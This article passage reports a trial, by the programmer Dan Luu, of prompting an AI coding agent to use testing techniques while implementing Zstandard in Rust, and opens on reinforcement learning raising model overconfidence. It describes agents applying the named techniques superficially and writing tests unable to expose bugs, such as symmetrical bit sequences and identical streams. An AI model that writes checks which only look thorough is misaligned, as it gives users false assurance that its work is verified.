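Reinforcement learning could add to this problem. A pass-or-fail reward is the same whether a model writes many different correct programs or always writes one, so it does nothing to preserve variety. When Ma, Wen and colleagues trained a model this way on mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence on wrong answers grew. A threshold that Li and colleagues chose for 2024 models could let through many more wrong programs from a model that repeats itself.

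### Telling agents how to test

The simplest remedy is to tell an agent to test its code better. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, published by the programmer Dan Luu in September 2026, compared 26 such prompt conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement the compression format Zstandard in Rust from the official specification, without access to the hidden tests. Luu also tried four longer files of testing instructions, known as skills, and ran every condition 80 times at each of two effort settings.

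The prompts named many established techniques. Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs, such as the rule that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Fuzzing runs the program on many random or altered inputs. Formal methods use mathematical proof or exhaustive search to check a program or a model of its design. One condition included no testing instructions, and another included only the instruction "Make no mistakes".

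Luu recorded six guesses in advance:

- Test-driven development, in which the agent writes tests before the code, would do worse than average (55% confidence).
- Formal methods would not do better (52%).
- "Make no mistakes" would not beat having no instructions (95%).
- None of the three published instruction files would do better (65% for two of them and 55% for the third).

Luu judged all six correct. Some of these judgements required interpretation, because "Make no mistakes" and two of the formal tools scored slightly above the condition with no instructions. Luu attributed the small lead of "Make no mistakes" to chance and thought one of the tools, ACL2, was unlikely to have caused its higher score. Luu also excluded the many runs that ran out of memory with that tool, which could have biased ACL2's result.

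No instruction greatly increased the share of runs that passed every hidden test, and runs without instructions had a pass rate well above average. According to their records, the agents usually applied the named technique superficially and relied on ordinary tests for the rest, which may explain these results.

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Agents wrote twice as many tests, but often missed the hard cases |
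| QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Fuzzing | 10 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and about half of those found real bugs |
| Differential testing, which compares separate implementations | 135 runs tried some form of it, but none built two full versions |
| Kani, a tool that checks Rust code by formal methods | One run found a non-trivial bug and fixed it |
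| TLA+, a language for modelling designs | 159 runs built a model, but Luu found none that led to a change in the Rust code |

Many tests could not have exposed the mistakes they were meant to catch. Zstandard sometimes splits data into four streams, and agents often tested this feature with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would pass. Other tests checked bit order with a sequence that was the same forwards and backwards. In differential testing, which compares the outputs of two versions of a program, agents wrote the same bug into both versions.

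Formal methods failed mostly because agents proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Some proofs restated their assumptions. Even a relevant proof covers only part of a working system. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a formally verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the runtime software that the program depended on.

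The trial therefore shows only that naming a technique does little, and the techniques themselves may still be effective. Its main results come from one model and one kind of program, although Luu saw similar behaviour in 40 runs per condition on the email protocol IMAP. The ranking of conditions is also unreliable. QuickCheck and Proptest are both property-based testing libraries, but QuickCheck was among the worst conditions and Proptest was among the best.

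A short instruction file that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification before coding, then to design checks that would distinguish between those readings. Agents were good at identifying risky areas, such as the order of bits, but some still tested bit order with a symmetrical sequence, which reads the same in either direction. They almost never followed the instruction to work out the right answer again in a fresh context. An instruction file adds no outside information about correct behaviour, so it can't correct a misread specification. In other projects, Luu has had better results by looking at an agent's tests and correcting its approach, but that requires someone who knows how to test the program.
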